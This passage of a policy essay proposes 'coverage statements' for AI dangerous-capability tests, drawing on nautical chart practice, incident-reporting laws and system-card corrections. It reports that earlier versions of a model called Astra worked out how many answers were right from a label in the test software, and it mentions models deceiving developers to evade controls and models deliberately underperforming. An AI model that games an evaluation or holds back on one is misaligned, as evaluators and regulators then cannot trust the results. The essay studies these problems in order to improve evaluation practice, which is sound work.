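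Developers might also fill the table with tests that are easy to run and unlikely to reveal anything. A test can't support a claim of absence if a dangerous model would fail it too. OpenAI may have run such a test when it asked models to predict which proteins would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the newer Astra scored 0.0%, which suggests that the score depended on something besides ability. OpenAI is retiring the test because of limitations it found in the transcripts, including that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test's software.

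A coverage statement can guard against this by including the score of a positive control (a model known to have the ability). If the control solves 80% of the company network tasks, Model X's failures are good evidence that it lacks the ability. If the control solves none, the testers should enter zero effective trials, however many times they ran the test. Publishing one example task would help readers judge the rest. For the most dangerous abilities, there may be no suitable control, and testers may have to use experts on parts of the task instead.

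There is good evidence that readers ignore caveats. Mariners struggled with a single grade shown as stars, even though they risked losing their ships. Even people who review system cards regularly skip parts of them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review in a regular series on such documents, admits to skipping over parts of a 319-page card.

A table helps a little, because it puts each gap beside the result it affects and fits on one page, but a hurried official may still skip the last column. Building the caveat into the decision would be safer. For instance, a company could list the rows it relies on in its release decision, so that anyone relying on the industrial plant result would have to write down that the rate might be 42%.

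The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a developer may have less reason to run a test if it can write "never assessed" and get credit for honesty. Charts give this worry some support, since an office can leave an area graded U for years without sending a survey ship.

An empty row should carry a consequence. Anthropic's 2025 policy took a similar approach by requiring stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was well below the danger threshold. A regulator could apply that rule to each route, requiring developers to treat an untested ability as present. It could also require a date for the missing test. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so a company that promises few tests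 faces little risk from that provision.

### Corrections after release

Charts improve partly because ships report errors in them. A captain who finds shallower water than the chart shows can tell a charting office, even if the ship never touched the bottom. The office can then publish a correction for everyone who uses the chart. In Britain, these corrections come out every week as notices to mariners.

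SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both deadlines are short enough to be useful, and a legal duty to report is stronger than a system that relies on ship captains to report voluntarily.

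However, the California law defines an incident mainly by harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher gives Model X better tools and it disables the simulated industrial plant. This shows that the published row is badly out of date, but the definition doesn't cover this result because the model hasn't hurt or deceived anyone.

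The reports also go to different readers. Chart corrections go to every navigator and specify which chart to change and where. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. One good reason for the exemption is that a detailed report might describe an attack that still works. But a customer who reads that California received four reports last year won't know which row of which coverage statement to distrust.

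The change logs in some system cards are closer to chart corrections. OpenAI updated the Astra card six days after publication to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show the model is reliable in every setting. Later that month it corrected Astra's scores on some medical tests, which it had run with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a log dated two days after release, in which one entry changes the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on a benchmark from "max" to "high". That detail belongs in the elicitation column.

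In both cases the developer decides what to correct. A coverage statement would work more like a chart if outsiders could report an error in a row and the developer had to answer by a fixed date. A dangerous finding could go first to a government institute, which would mark the row "under review" without saying why. Readers wouldn't get the details, but they would know to stop relying on the old result.

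### What could start now

Developers could fill in much of the table today, because they only have to write down what they did. They know how many tasks they used, how often they ran them, how many tokens each run could use, which version they tested and when. They also know which outside teams took part and for how long. An auditor could check all of this against the developer's records. Once people agree on which rows to list, marking the empty ones takes almost no work.

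Reporting the effective number of trials would take slightly more work. The developer would have to publish results for each task from models that sometimes succeed, so that readers could estimate how similar repeated runs are. It could then state a bound on the success rate, as long as it specified the mix of tasks the bound covers. Nobody yet knows how to turn a bound on simulated networks into a bound on real companies.

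The elicitation column and the note about underperformance need research, because there is no accepted measure of the testers' skill or of the chance that a model held back. For now, both have to be described in words, and two results with the same rate bound may deserve quite different amounts of trust.

Expiry dates are harder to set for AI evaluations than for nautical charts. The IHO can set a resurvey cycle because hydrographic offices have long experience of how quickly channels silt up. Researchers have no comparable record for AI models, but a crude rule would be better than none. A cyber evaluation result could expire after three months, or sooner if anyone shows that new tools greatly improve the model's performance on similar tasks.

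Researchers should also test the table on readers before a regulator adopts it. They could show the Model X statement to officials and buyers, take it away after a few minutes, and ask whether the model can hide malicious code in other firms' software. Anyone who answers "no" has misread the empty row. If many people make that mistake, the format needs to change.
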